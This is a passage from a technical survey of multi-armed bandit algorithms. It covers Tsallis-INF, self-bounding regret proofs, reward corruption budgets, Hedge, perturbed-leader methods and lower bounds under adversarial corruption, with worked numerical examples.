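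Earlier algorithms with these regularizers needed extra mechanisms. EXP3++ uses entropy and adds exploration. BROAD, Wei and Luo's algorithm, uses the log barrier and repeatedly restarts to adjust its learning rate. According to Zimmert and Seldin, the stochastic bound of EXP3++ exceeds the best possible by a factor of log T and that of BROAD by a factor of K. In the adversarial regime, the factors are √(log K) and √(log T), respectively. Zimmert and Seldin also show that a learner who knew the gaps could get logarithmic stochastic regret with any fixed power α below 1. However, that version's adversarial guarantee is of order T^α + T^(1−α), which is √T only when α is 1/2.

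The calculation above is only a heuristic, because it treats the difference between the estimated totals as exactly Δ_i t. When the learner plays an arm with probability 1/(Δ_i² t), it divides each observed loss by that small probability. The standard deviation of the difference is then of order Δ_i t, as large as the difference itself. Confidence intervals for the gaps are therefore too wide to be useful at this rate of exploration, so the proof cannot rely on them.

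### Regret that limits itself

The proof starts from a standard bound for FTRL. One part of the regret comes from noise in the loss estimates and the other from the penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out. In the proof for Exp3, every arm contributes up to 1 per round to the noise, even if the learner hardly ever plays it. With the square-root regularizer, the squared estimate has weight w_i^(3/2) instead of w_i, so the contribution is at most √w_i. The penalty has the same form. Including the learning rate, and writing w_{t,i} for the expected probability of arm i in round t, the bound is

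regret ≤ B Σ_t Σ_i √(w_{t,i}/t)

for some constant B, apart from smaller terms. In any round, the sum of √w_{t,i} over the arms is at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t over the rounds is at most 2√T. This gives the adversarial bound of 2B√(KT).

In the stochastic regime, the best arm is the obstacle. Its probability is close to 1 in nearly every round, so it alone adds about 2B√T. Zimmert and Seldin remove it with a sharper bound on the noise. An arm that the learner almost always plays has almost exact loss estimates, and its contribution is really at most √w(1 − w). This is no more than 1 − w, the total probability of the other arms. A similar step removes the best arm from the penalty. What remains is

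regret ≤ B Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(w_{t,i}/t) + D,

where i* is the best arm and D is a smaller term. For the less noisy estimates, Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, give B = 5/4 and a D of about 14K log T.

The second ingredient is a lower bound on the regret, the *self-bounding constraint*:

regret ≥ Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i w_{t,i} − C.

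The constraint requires the pseudo-regret to be at least the sum, over suboptimal arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays, minus a constant C. In the stochastic regime, it holds with equality and C = 0. It has to hold only over all T rounds, so it may fail earlier.

Take C = 0 first. The regret equals twice itself minus itself. Applying the upper bound to the doubled term and the lower bound to the subtracted one gives

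regret ≤ Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} [2B√(w_{t,i}/t) − Δ_i w_{t,i}] + 2D.

The learner's actual probabilities are hard to describe, but the proof does not need them. It replaces each w_{t,i} with whatever value makes its bracket largest. That value is B²/(Δ_i² t), and the bracket is then B²/(Δ_i t). The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most log T + 1, so

regret ≤ B² Σ_{i≠i*} (log T + 1)/Δ_i + 2D.

The worst-case probability B²/(Δ_i² t) is the exploration rate from the heuristic, up to a constant. The bracket is smaller at higher probabilities because the gap-weighted plays grow faster than the square-root term, and at lower ones because the square-root term is itself small. The argument uses only averages, so it doesn't bound how much regret varies between runs.

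With ordinary importance weighting, Zimmert and Seldin's full theorem bounds pseudo-regret by 4√(KT) + 1 against any adversary. In the stochastic regime, it is at most

Σ_{i≠i*} (4 log T + 12)/Δ_i + 4 log T + 1/Δ + √K + 8.

These constants are small enough for the bounds to be useful in practice. For two ads with a gap of 0.2 and a million visitors, the stochastic bound is 406. Ordinary elimination loses about 276 in the same example, while BARBAR and SAO lose more than 75,000 with the constants from their proofs. The adversarial bound is 5,658, about 3.4 times the bound for an Exp3 learner that knows T.

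The less noisy estimates reduce the main term of the stochastic bound to Σ log T/Δ_i, twice the Lai–Robbins lower bound when mean losses are near one half. They also halve the main term of the adversarial bound, to 2√(KT). However, they add 28K log T to the stochastic bound, so in the two-ad example that bound rises to about 896.

### What corruption adds

When C is positive, the proof subtracts only a fraction λ of the regret, with λ between 0 and 1. It starts from regret = (1 + λ) regret − λ regret and applies the same two bounds. Since 1 + λ is at most 2, each bracket is at most

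2B√(w_{t,i}/t) − λΔ_i w_{t,i} ≤ B²/(λΔ_i t).

Write H for B² Σ_{i≠i*} (log T + 1)/Δ_i, the main part of the bound without corruption. Then

regret ≤ H/λ + λC + 2D.

If C is at most H, setting λ = 1 gives H + C, so corruption at most doubles the main term. If C is larger, the best choice is λ = √(H/C), which gives 2√(HC), so the regret grows with the square root of the corruption. The learner does not need to know λ because it appears only in the proof.

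A corruption budget of C leads to a self-bounding constraint with the constant 2C. As an earlier section showed, the shortfall against any fixed arm changes by at most 2C between the clean and the corrupted rewards. Against the originally best arm, the clean shortfall is exactly the gap-weighted number of plays. Tsallis-INF's regret on corrupted rewards is therefore of order

Σ_i log T/Δ_i + √(C Σ_i log T/Δ_i).

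On clean rewards, the last term becomes a term of order C. This improves on BARBAR's bound, which has KC and an extra logarithm.

With a budget of 300 in the two-ad example, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most 970 on the corrupted rewards and 1,570 on the clean ones. Elimination with wider intervals has about the same clean regret but needs the budget as an input. Once the budget exceeds about 11,500, Tsallis-INF's budget-dependent bound on corrupted regret is larger than its adversarial bound of 5,658, which does not depend on the budget.

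For the earlier example with ten arms, nine gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, Tsallis-INF's clean bound with all constants dropped is about 1,240 without corruption, 1,340 for C = 100 and 6,240 for C = 5,000. All three figures are below those for the multi-layer race, BARBAR, BARBAT and SAMBA. However, the guarantees for the race and BARBAR apply to individual runs, whereas Tsallis-INF's applies to pseudo-regret.

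When the learner sees all payoffs, as in the experts problem, a square-root term does not require a special regularizer. Ito proved that Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has regret of order log K/Δ + √(C log K/Δ), and that the square root is the best possible dependence on C.

Some corruption does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards arbitrarily, as long as the best arm still leads each arm i by at least Δ_i in expectation in every round. Each play of arm i then adds at least Δ_i to the shortfall against the best arm. The pseudo-regret is at least that shortfall, so the self-bounding constraint holds with C = 0. For example, an adversary that removes every click on the worse ad in half of the million rounds uses a budget of about 200,000. A bound that depends on the budget would be nearly useless, but the bound of 406 still applies. The same reasoning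 applies to ads whose click rates rise and fall together.

### Tests against UCB and Thompson sampling

Zimmert and Seldin compared both versions of Tsallis-INF with UCB1, Thompson sampling, Exp3, EXP3++ and BROAD over ten million rounds, averaging 100 runs for each setting. The first experiment used random rewards with a mean of (1 + Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 − Δ)/2 for the others, and covered several gaps and numbers of arms. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates, and then by the version with ordinary importance weighting. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ did worse, with roughly equal regret. BROAD's regret was so large that Zimmert and Seldin ruled it out for practical use.

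These results suggest that protection against an adversary need not make an algorithm worse on random rewards, since Tsallis-INF easily beat UCB1 in the setting UCB1 was designed for. But all the means were close to one half, where the Lai–Robbins lower bound is closest to Tsallis-INF's guarantee. When the means are close to 0 or 1, the rewards have lower variance, which a purely stochastic algorithm can exploit.

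The second experiment kept the gap Δ fixed but changed the mean losses between phases, each 1.6 times as long as the one before. In some phases the expected loss was 0 for the best arm and Δ for the others, and in the rest it was 1 − Δ for the best arm and 1 for the others. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the changes hardly affected the other algorithms. Zimmert and Seldin describe this as the first experimental evidence that Thompson sampling is unsuitable for adversarial environments.

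Averages can mislead a learner here. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and, when a phase with high losses ends, the learner has played the best arm 10,000 times at an average loss of 0.9 and the worse arm 100 times at an average loss of 1. The losses now fall to 0 for the best arm and 0.1 for the worse arm. Twenty plays of the worse arm reduce its average to 0.85, while twenty plays of the best arm reduce its average only to 0.898. The worse arm now looks better, and each further play lowers its average again. The learner can stay with it until the losses rise, and since the phases keep getting longer, one such mistake can affect a fixed share of all rounds.

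Tsallis-INF avoids this trap because it compares the arms' estimated total losses over all rounds, not their average losses over the rounds in which it played them. When the losses of all arms rise or fall together, their estimated totals shift by the same amount on average, and adding the same amount to every total does not change the probabilities of playing the arms.

### When several arms are equally good

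Zimmert and Seldin's logarithmic bound requires a single best arm because their proof removes only one arm from the sum of √(w_{t,i}/t). If two ads are tied for best and the learner shows each half the time, the second one remains in the sum and adds a term of order √T. Subtracting the gap-weighted plays doesn't offset this term, because the second ad's gap is 0. Switching between the two ads adds no regret, which suggests that the problem lies in the proof and not in the algorithm.

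Zimmert and Seldin tested this with one arm that had a mean loss of 9/16 and a growing number of arms with a mean loss of 7/16. Across 1,000 runs, the regret fell as they added more best arms. They conjectured that the theorem holds without a unique best arm.

Ito (2021), in *Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds*, proved the conjecture for the stochastic regime. The main change is the benchmark. Zimmert and Seldin compare the learner with one fixed arm, while Ito compares it with the distribution FTRL would choose in each round if only the best arms were available, so moving probability between best arms no longer counts against the learner.

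With corruption, the new bound has an additional term, D′, which bounds how far the adversary can separate the arms that were originally tied for best. It is zero when the rewards are independent draws but can be as large as C. For example, an adversary that favours one of two equally good ads may add a term linear in C to the bound, even on the corrupted benchmark. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023) has the same term in its bounds and leaves open whether it is necessary. The √C guarantee is therefore fully proven only when a single arm is best before corruption.

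Jin and colleagues also extended the result to entropy, the log barrier and other powers of Tsallis entropy, without assuming a single best arm. Their algorithm gives every arm its own learning rate, based on how often the learner has played it. For the log barrier, the learning rate of arm i is roughly √(log T/n_i), where n_i is its expected number of plays so far. If n_i is about log T/Δ_i², this rate is about Δ_i, as the earlier formula requires for α = 0, so the learner doesn't need to know the gap.

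The resulting bounds are still weaker than those for the square root. In the adversarial regime, the regret bound is of order √(KT log T) for the log barrier and √(KT) log T for entropy. In the stochastic regime, the entropy bound has a factor of (log T)² instead of log T. The stochastic bounds also add a 1/Δ term to Σ 1/Δ_i for each best arm. With nine best arms and one worse arm with a gap of 0.1, this raises the sum from 10 to 100.

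Other powers can be better under different feedback. Jin and colleagues consider a learner who plays one arm in each round but observes the loss of another, so exploring adds no regret. With the power 2/3, the learner's regret in the stochastic regime is of order √(Σ_i K/Δ_i²), which does not grow with T, while its adversarial regret is still of order √(KT).

### A continuous path between the regimes

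Zimmert and Seldin derive the adversarial and logarithmic bounds separately. For the logarithmic bound, they maximize each bracket on its own and ignore the constraint that probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. When gaps are small, the maximizer B²/(Δ_i² t) can exceed 1 in early rounds, so the proof allows for more plays than can occur.

Masoudian and Seldin keep the limit on the probabilities and choose λ at the same time as the worst-case probabilities. Let S be the sum of 1/Δ_i over the worse arms. In the early rounds, up to about round S²/K, the limit matters and the regret grows like √(Kt). After that, the earlier calculation applies and the regret grows logarithmically. The main term falls from S log T to

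S log(T(K − 1)/S²).

With nine gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, S is 90 and the early stage lasts about 900 rounds. The logarithm falls from 13.8 to 7.0, which roughly halves the main term.

The improvement is larger when there is a lot of corruption. The main term is now √(CS log(T(K − 1)/(CS))), where C is the constant in the self-bounding constraint, or twice the corruption budget. The logarithm is replaced by 1 if it is less than 1. The table gives the main terms for the ten-arm example, with constants dropped.

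| C | Zimmert and Seldin | Masoudian and Seldin | Adversarial bound, √(KT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,120 | 640 | 3,160 |
| 10,000 | 3,530 | 1,440 | 3,160 |
| 100,000 | 11,150 | 3,000 | 3,160 |

For C = 10,000, the older corruption bound is no better than the bound for fully adversarial rewards, while the new one is less than half as large. When C reaches T(K − 1)/S, which is 100,000 here, the new bound becomes √((K − 1)T), the adversarial rate. The guarantee therefore moves gradually from the stochastic regime to the adversarial one as corruption increases.

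Masoudian and Seldin state the result for any algorithm whose regret is at most B Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(w_{t,i}/t) + D. Proving this inequality for a new problem gives the adversarial, stochastic and corrupted bounds together. Masoudian and Seldin apply the theorem to an existing algorithm for problems with many steps. Zimmert and Seldin had already used the self-bounding argument for dueling bandits, in which the learner sees only which of two arms wins.

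Other problems need a different regularizer. *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (Zimmert, Luo and Wei, 2019) studies a learner who chooses a set of arms in each round and sees the loss of each arm in the set. The learner sees the loss of an arm outside the best set only by including it, as in the usual bandit problem, but it sees the losses of arms in the best set in almost every round, which is closer to the experts problem. The regularizer therefore combines the square root of x_i, the probability that the learner includes arm i, with an entropy term for 1 − x_i. The square root dominates when x_i is near 0, and the entropy term dominates when x_i is near 1.

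The effect is clearest when the learner may choose any set of arms and losses can be negative. The learner should include exactly the arms with negative mean loss. In the stochastic regime, an arm with mean loss Δ_i > 0 adds regret of order log T/Δ_i, because the learner must keep trying it. An arm with mean loss −Δ_i adds only order 1/Δ_i, regardless of T. With d arms, the adversarial regret is of order d√T. Zimmert and colleagues show that both bounds are optimal up to constants.

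### Adding noise instead of solving for probabilities

*Follow the perturbed leader* reaches similar guarantees without calculating the probabilities in advance. In each round, the learner subtracts a random amount from every arm's estimated total loss and plays the arm with the lowest result. The distribution of the noise plays the same role as the regularizer in FTRL. Suppose the noise is √t times a random number that exceeds z with probability about 1/z² when z is large. An arm whose estimated total loss is Δ_i t above the best arm's is then played only if its random number exceeds about Δ_i √t. This happens with probability about 1/(Δ_i² t), the same rate as for Tsallis-INF.

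*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, 2026) reports that several papers since 2023, beginning with one by Honda, Ito and Tsuchiya, have proved best-of-both-worlds guarantees for perturbed-leader methods.

Choosing the arm takes little computation, but importance weighting still requires the probability of the arm the learner played. *Geometric resampling* estimates it by repeating the draw with fresh noise until the same arm is selected again. If the arm has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, which is the factor used in importance weighting. Averaged over the arms, it takes K draws per round, each with K random numbers, or about K² operations. Chen, Lee and Honda reduced this to nearly K operations in 2025.

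For ordinary bandits, a perturbed leader saves little computation over Tsallis-INF at best, because one Newton step also takes about K operations and a few steps suffice. It can save more when the learner chooses sets of arms, because FTRL must then optimize over all mixtures of the permitted sets, while a perturbed leader only has to find the best set for one list of noisy totals. If any set of m arms is permitted, sorting the list is enough.

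### When the best arm loses little

The adversarial rate √(KT) is a worst-case rate that does not improve when losses are small. A *first-order bound* replaces T with L*, the smallest expected total loss of any fixed arm. Suppose a company sends each of a million requests to one of ten servers, and a failed request counts as a loss of 1. If the best server would fail on 1 percent of the requests, L* is 10,000. Then √(KL*) is about 316, compared with 3,162 for √(KT).

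Unlike most bounds in this field, a first-order bound depends on whether the learner counts losses or rewards. For ads with click rates near 1 percent, almost every showing has a loss of 1. L* is then close to T, so the bound gives no improvement.

Earlier algorithms did not combine the best first-order rate with the best worst-case rate. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret depends on L* and on the variance of the losses, but its worst-case bound is √(KT log T). Pogodin and Lattimore reached √(KT) in the worst case, but their first-order term has an extra factor of log T. In October 2026, Zhang removed the extra logarithm with an efficient algorithm that does not need to know L* or T. Its regret is of order √(KL*) + K against any adversary and Σ_i log T/Δ_i in the stochastic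 regime with a single best arm.

For Tsallis-INF itself, rarely played arms prevent the noise term in the proof from being bounded in terms of the learner's total loss. Suppose only arm i has a loss in some round, and that loss is 1. The learner's expected loss is then w_i, but the noise term is √w_i. For w_i = 0.0001, the noise term is 0.01, a hundred times the expected loss.

Zhang's algorithm still calculates the Tsallis-INF probabilities x_i, but it draws the arm from adjusted probabilities:

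q_i = max(x_i/Z − 4η_t√x_i, 0).

The learner chooses Z so that the q_i sum to 1. The adjustment slightly raises the probabilities of common arms and lowers those of rare ones, some of them to zero. The learner estimates the played arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by q_i + 2η_t√x_i. This makes the estimate slightly too low on average but keeps it from becoming very large. The learning rate is 1/√(K + the learner's loss so far), so it falls slowly when the learner's losses are small.

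With these changes, bias and noise together contribute at most order η_t√K times the learner's expected loss in each round. Summing over rounds gives the first-order bound. For random losses, Zhang bounds the regret by square roots of the worse arms' probabilities, then applies the self-bounding argument.

The constants are much larger than those of Tsallis-INF. The stochastic bound has a factor of more than 2,000 in front of Σ_i log T/Δ_i. For the two ads and a million visitors, this gives about 160,000, while the greatest possible expected loss is 200,000. The logarithmic guarantee also requires independent draws from fixed distributions, so it does not cover corrupted rewards.

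## How much regret corruption must cause

How much regret corruption must cause depends on whether regret is measured on clean or corrupted rewards, and on whether the bound is for *realized* regret (the regret of a single run) or for pseudo-regret. It can also depend on whether the learner must have logarithmic regret when C is 0. The earlier sections stated that any algorithm's regret must include a term of order C, and that Tsallis-INF's regret grows only like √C when C is large. Both statements are true because they concern different kinds of regret.

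| Rewards that count | Kind of regret | Logarithmic when C = 0? | How regret must grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Pseudo-regret | Required or not | Like C |
| Corrupted | Realized regret | Required | Like C, for some budgets |
| Corrupted | Realized regret | Not required | No faster than √(KT), up to logarithms |
| Corrupted | Pseudo-regret | Required or not | Like √C, until it reaches √(KT) |

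### Clean rewards: making two arms look alike

Suppose that, before corruption, one arm gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives 0, and a coin toss decides which is which. For the first C rounds, the adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the learner can only guess during these rounds. On average, it plays the worse arm half the time and so incurs regret of C/2, measured on the clean rewards. This holds even if the learner knows C and sees both arms' rewards, so the same argument covers the experts problem.

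A small gap does not protect the learner either. Each mistake loses fewer clicks, but the adversary can hide the difference for longer. The two ads with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 both appear to have a rate of 0.4 if the adversary removes a third of the better ad's clicks. This uses an average of 0.2 units of corruption per round, so a budget of 300 lasts about 1,500 rounds. A site that cannot tell the ads apart loses an average of 0.1 clicks per visitor, or 150 in total, which is again C/2.

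The loss also does not grow in proportion to the number of arms. With one good arm and nine equally bad ones, the adversary still only needs to lower the good arm's rewards. The learner guesses wrong nine times out of ten and loses 0.9C.

Gupta and colleagues use a variant that also explains why Exp3 seems to avoid this regret. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the rewards of the two arms with probability 1/2, so both arms look like fair coins to the learner. For C = 100, this takes 200 rounds, of which about 100 are swapped. The learner collects about 100, and so does each arm, so regret on the corrupted rewards is close to zero. This is because the learner falls about 50 behind the better arm in the unswapped rounds and gets about 50 ahead of it in the swapped rounds. The gain in the swapped rounds is an effect of the corruption, and on clean rewards the learner's regret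 is about 100.

### Corrupted rewards: single runs

If regret is measured with the corrupted rewards, rounds in which all arms give the same reward add no regret, so the adversary needs a different attack. Lykouris and colleagues found one by adapting Auer and Chiang's impossibility proof. Suppose an algorithm's pseudo-regret is at most c log T/Δ on every stochastic problem with two arms, for some constant c. Then for any ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, there is a budget C between T^ε and T^ε′ with which an adversary can cause regret of order C, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

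Auer and Chiang's adversary changes an arm's mean partway through and keeps it changed, which could require corruption proportional to T. In the version by Lykouris and colleagues, the early rewards are corrupted and the later ones are genuine, so the corruption ends when the mean changes.

Suppose arm 1 has a true mean of 0.6 and arm 2 has a true mean of 0.5. For the first 10,000 rounds, the adversary lowers arm 1's mean to 0.4, which uses about 2,000 units of corruption. A learner with logarithmic regret soon plays arm 1 very rarely. As in Auer and Chiang's proof, there must be a long stretch in which the learner would try arm 1 only a few times, and the adversary times the attack to end just before that stretch.

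With so few observations, the learner may well fail to detect that arm 1's mean has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. If it keeps playing arm 2 until round 30,000, it earns 2,000 less than arm 1 would have over those 20,000 rounds. It had earned 1,000 more than arm 1 would have during the attack, so its total regret is about 1,000, half of the corruption.

This theorem applies to Tsallis-INF. The algorithm's √C bound still holds because it bounds pseudo-regret, which averages over runs. Runs in which the learner switches soon after round 10,000 have a regret of about −1,000, and they offset the runs with high regret.

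Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound on average regret when negative regret counts as zero, so that good runs cannot offset bad ones. For some C in the same range, this average is at least of order T^(ε−δ) for every δ > 0. The result extends to algorithms whose stochastic regret is of order (log T)^β with β < 2. It does not cover SAO, whose stochastic regret has at least two factors of log T. SAO's high-probability regret guarantee remains of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, however large C is.

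### Hedge when the learner sees every loss

The experts problem is simpler, and its best possible rates are known exactly up to constants. Hedge follows expert i with probability proportional to exp(−η_t L_i), where L_i is the expert's total observed loss and the learning rate η_t falls like √(log K/t). Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, proved that its expected regret on clean losses is at most of order

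log K/Δ + C.

The bound does not grow with T, because the learner sees every expert's loss and never has to follow a bad expert to learn about it. Hedge achieves this bound without taking Δ or C as input, and it still guarantees regret of order √(T log K) against adversarial losses.

The proof is short if the learner knows Δ and uses a fixed rate of η = Δ/2. Write ℓ̃_{t,i} for the corrupted loss of expert i in round t, p_{t,i} for the probability of following it, and i* for the best expert. The standard bound for exponential weights gives

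corrupted regret ≤ log K/η + η Σ_t Σ_i p_{t,i} (ℓ̃_{t,i} − ℓ̃_{t,i*})².

Each square is at most 1, and it is 0 for the best expert. For every worse expert, Δ_i/Δ is at least 1, so the square is at most Δ_i/Δ. The double sum is therefore at most the clean pseudo-regret divided by Δ. Call the expected clean pseudo-regret R. Moving from corrupted to clean losses adds at most 2C, so

R ≤ log K/η + 2C + (η/Δ)R.

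With η = Δ/2, the last term is R/2, and moving it to the left side gives R ≤ 4 log K/Δ + 4C. The analysis of Tsallis-INF also bounds the regret by an expression that contains the regret itself. No choice of corrupted losses can make a squared term exceed 1, so the corruption enters the original inequality only through the term 2C.

A decreasing learning rate adds a term to the regret bound that depends on the entropy of the probabilities in each round. Amir and colleagues show that this term is at most a fraction of the regret plus an amount that shrinks exponentially, so the order of the bound stays the same.

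The way the learner applies the decreasing rate affects its regret. Hedge multiplies the total L_i by the current rate, while online mirror descent multiplies each loss by the rate at the time the loss arrived, so early losses count for more than later ones. The two methods are identical if the rate is fixed. Amir and colleagues prove that with a decreasing rate, mirror descent's regret can be of order C/Δ.

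Suppose there are two experts with a gap of 0.1, and for the first 100 rounds an adversary makes the better one look worse by 1 per round. Under Hedge, the better expert is then 100 behind and catches up after 1,000 uncorrupted rounds, by which time the learner has lost about 110 in total. Under mirror descent with a rate proportional to 1/√t, the false losses have a combined weight of about 18.6, while each later round has a weight of less than 0.1. The better expert catches up around round 10,600, when the learner has lost about 1,060.

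### Shrinking the gap instead of hiding it

When regret is measured on the corrupted losses, Ito's bound for the same algorithm is log K/Δ + √(C log K/Δ), which implies the result of Amir and colleagues. The square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors, so √(C log K/Δ) is at most (C + log K/Δ)/2, and converting to clean losses adds 2C. Their result does not imply Ito's, because a bound with an additive C term does not imply one that grows only as √C.

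The difference also matters when comparing Hedge with follow the leader. With two experts, a corruption of C can keep the wrong expert ahead for only order C/Δ rounds, so follow the leader also has clean regret of order 1/Δ + C, and Hedge's bound on clean regret is no better. Ito describes the √C bound as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge is more robust than follow the leader.

His matching lower bound shows what an adversary can still achieve when corrupted losses count. Hiding the gap completely is useless, since the learner then loses nothing by choosing wrongly. Leaving most of the gap is not much better, since the learner soon finds the best expert. The adversary does most damage by shrinking the gap from Δ to some smaller Δ′:

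1. Shrinking the gap takes less than Δ units per round, so the budget lasts for at least C/Δ rounds.
2. With a gap of Δ′, the learner needs order log K/Δ′² rounds to find the best expert.
3. The adversary chooses Δ′ so that the budget lasts just that long, which gives Δ′ = √(Δ log K/C).
4. Over C/Δ rounds, the learner loses order Δ′ per round, or √(C log K/Δ) in total.

With ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the attack lasts 10,000 rounds and reduces the gap to about 0.015. A learner that guesses in every round has regret of about 137 on the corrupted losses and 900 on the clean losses, where each wrong choice still adds 0.1.

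The construction also works for bandits. A bandit learner needs order K/Δ′² rounds to find the best arm, so K replaces log K, and Ito's lower bound is of order

K/Δ + √(CK/Δ),

or √(KT) if that is smaller. For ten arms with the same gap and budget, the corruption term is 316, about twice the 152 for experts.

### The remaining logarithm for bandits

When all the gaps are equal, Tsallis-INF's corruption term is √(CK log T/Δ), which exceeds Ito's lower bound by a factor of √(log T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds. Ito's bound applies to every algorithm, including those that do badly on some stochastic problems. A lower bound that applied only to algorithms that do reasonably well on all stochastic problems, as the Lai–Robbins bound does, might contain a logarithm. Ito conjectured that it would, and that Tsallis-INF's bound is optimal up to a constant.

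Two results suggest that the conjecture is too pessimistic. For fixed arms, Masoudian and Seldin's refined analysis replaces log T in the corruption term with roughly log(T/C), so the excess almost disappears when C is nearly proportional to T.

The second result removes log T from the corruption term altogether. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study problems in which each arm is a known list of d numbers and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which d = K and no arm reveals anything about another. The corruption term of their algorithm is then of order

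√(CK log K) × Δ^(−129/256).

An exponent of −128/256 would match Ito's dependence on the gap exactly. The excess is a factor of Δ^(−1/256), about 1.01 for a gap of 0.1.

In exchange, the main term gains a factor of log K. The bound also has an additive term that depends on the arms and their gaps but not on T or C. For fixed arms, a long enough run and a budget much larger than log T, the new bound is smaller than Tsallis-INF's by a factor that grows like √(log T), so Ito's conjecture fails under these conditions. The exact rate remains open because of the factor √(log K) and the small excess in the exponent, and because the additive term may dominate in shorter runs.

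### The bounds at a million rounds

The table compares four algorithms for ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, over a million rounds. It omits all constants, and each column label shows which rewards are used to measure regret. Expected regret on clean rewards cannot exceed 100,000 for any learner.

| C | BARBAR, clean | BARBAT, clean | Tsallis-INF, clean | Exp3, clean | Tsallis-INF, corrupted | Exp3, corrupted |
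|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,400 | 21,100 | 1,240 | 4,800 | 1,240 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 24,400 | 21,200 | 1,340 | 4,900 | 1,340 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 33,400 | 22,100 | 2,240 | 5,800 | 2,240 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | above 100,000 | 31,100 | 11,240 | 14,800 | 3,160 | 4,800 |

Let H be Tsallis-INF's regret bound without corruption, here 1,240. On corrupted rewards, its regret is at most of order H + C, H + √(HC) and √(KT), and the table shows the smallest of the three. H + √(HC) is smaller than H + C only when C exceeds H. The choice of benchmark makes no difference until then, which is why Tsallis-INF's two columns agree in the first three rows.

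Exp3 has smaller bounds than BARBAR and BARBAT in every row, even though it does not use the randomness. Over a million rounds, the extra logarithms in BARBAR's and BARBAT's bounds make them larger than Exp3's. Over a hundred million, BARBAT's bound without corruption is 35,400, which is smaller than Exp3's 48,000.

On corrupted rewards, Zimmert and Seldin's bound H + √(HC) reaches the adversarial rate √(KT) = 3,160 when C is about 3,000. Beyond that, their corruption guarantee is no better than the adversarial one. Masoudian and Seldin's corruption term, as shown earlier, reaches the adversarial rate only when C is about 100,000. Ito's lower bound reaches √(KT) at the same point, where C = ΔT. An adversary with that budget could hide the gap in every round, so no algorithm can benefit much from the randomness of the original rewards.

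When regret is measured on the clean rewards, every algorithm's bound contains a term of at least order C. Once C is well above √(KT), about 3,160 in this example, this term exceeds the adversarial rate, and an algorithm that exploits randomness has little advantage over Exp3. BARBAR's KC term reaches √(KT) at a much smaller C of √(T/K), or about 316.

### What elimination methods add

The step used for Hedge also turns Tsallis-INF's regret bound of H + √(HC) on corrupted rewards into a bound of order H + C on clean ones, with no factor of K multiplying C. For expected regret with a single best arm, this answers the question Gupta and colleagues left open about that factor. Hu and Chen themselves list Tsallis-INF with the bound C + Σ_i log T/Δ_i, which has one fewer logarithmic factor than BARBAT's.

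The case for BARBAT is therefore that it extends easily to batches and teams of learners and avoids the optimization problem that FTRL methods usually solve in every round. Liu and colleagues note that the solutions are approximate and that their errors must shrink as T grows, or their sum over T rounds could exceed the regret bound. This matters little for Tsallis-INF, but more when the learner chooses sets of arms. BARBAT's guarantees also allow ties for the best arm, whereas FTRL methods, according to Hu and Chen, still need a unique best action in most settings beyond the ordinary bandit.

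BARBAR's bound, unlike Tsallis-INF's, also covers individual runs, but elimination methods lack a good fallback for heavy corruption. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a remedy that replaces the slowest layers of their race with SAPO and uses it with probability T^(−a), where the learner chooses a below 1/2 in advance. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on the arms, pseudo-regret is of order C if C is at most T^a, and of order T^(1/2+a) otherwise. With a million rounds and a = 1/4, the first guarantee covers corruption budgets only up to about 32, and the second allows regret of about 31,600, ten times the adversarial rate for ten arms. Tsallis-INF reaches the adversarial rate without choosing such a threshold.

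## Attackers who see the learner's choice before corrupting it

BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF draw arms at random, and their guarantees assume a weak adversary, which commits to its changes before the draw. A strong adversary chooses them after seeing which arm was drawn. In the example with two ads and a million visitors, a weak adversary needs at least 97,000 units of corruption to make Tsallis-INF show the worse ad almost every time, while a strong one needs about 350.

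### The protocol and the new budget

Each round with a strong adversary has four steps:

1. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities.
2. That arm produces a random reward.
3. The adversary sees the arm and the reward, and may replace the reward with another value.
4. The learner sees only the replacement.

The budget now counts only the changes to rewards the learner sees. If I_t is the arm played in round t, then

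Σ_t |r̃_t(I_t) − r_t(I_t)| ≤ C.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Wang, Zuo and colleagues use "attack" when the adversary sees the learner's choice first and "corruption" only for the weak adversary, who doesn't. Ito calls these two models "targeted corruption" and "oblivious corruption". Regret below is measured on clean rewards unless stated otherwise.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by large commercial systems in which separate modules choose the arm, record the reward and update the learner. An intruder between two modules sees both the arm and the reward before changing anything. A bot that visits a website also sees the ad before deciding whether to click, but it uses up a visit whichever ad appears. The weak budget, which counts every round the adversary prepares to corrupt, therefore better describes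 what the bot uses up.

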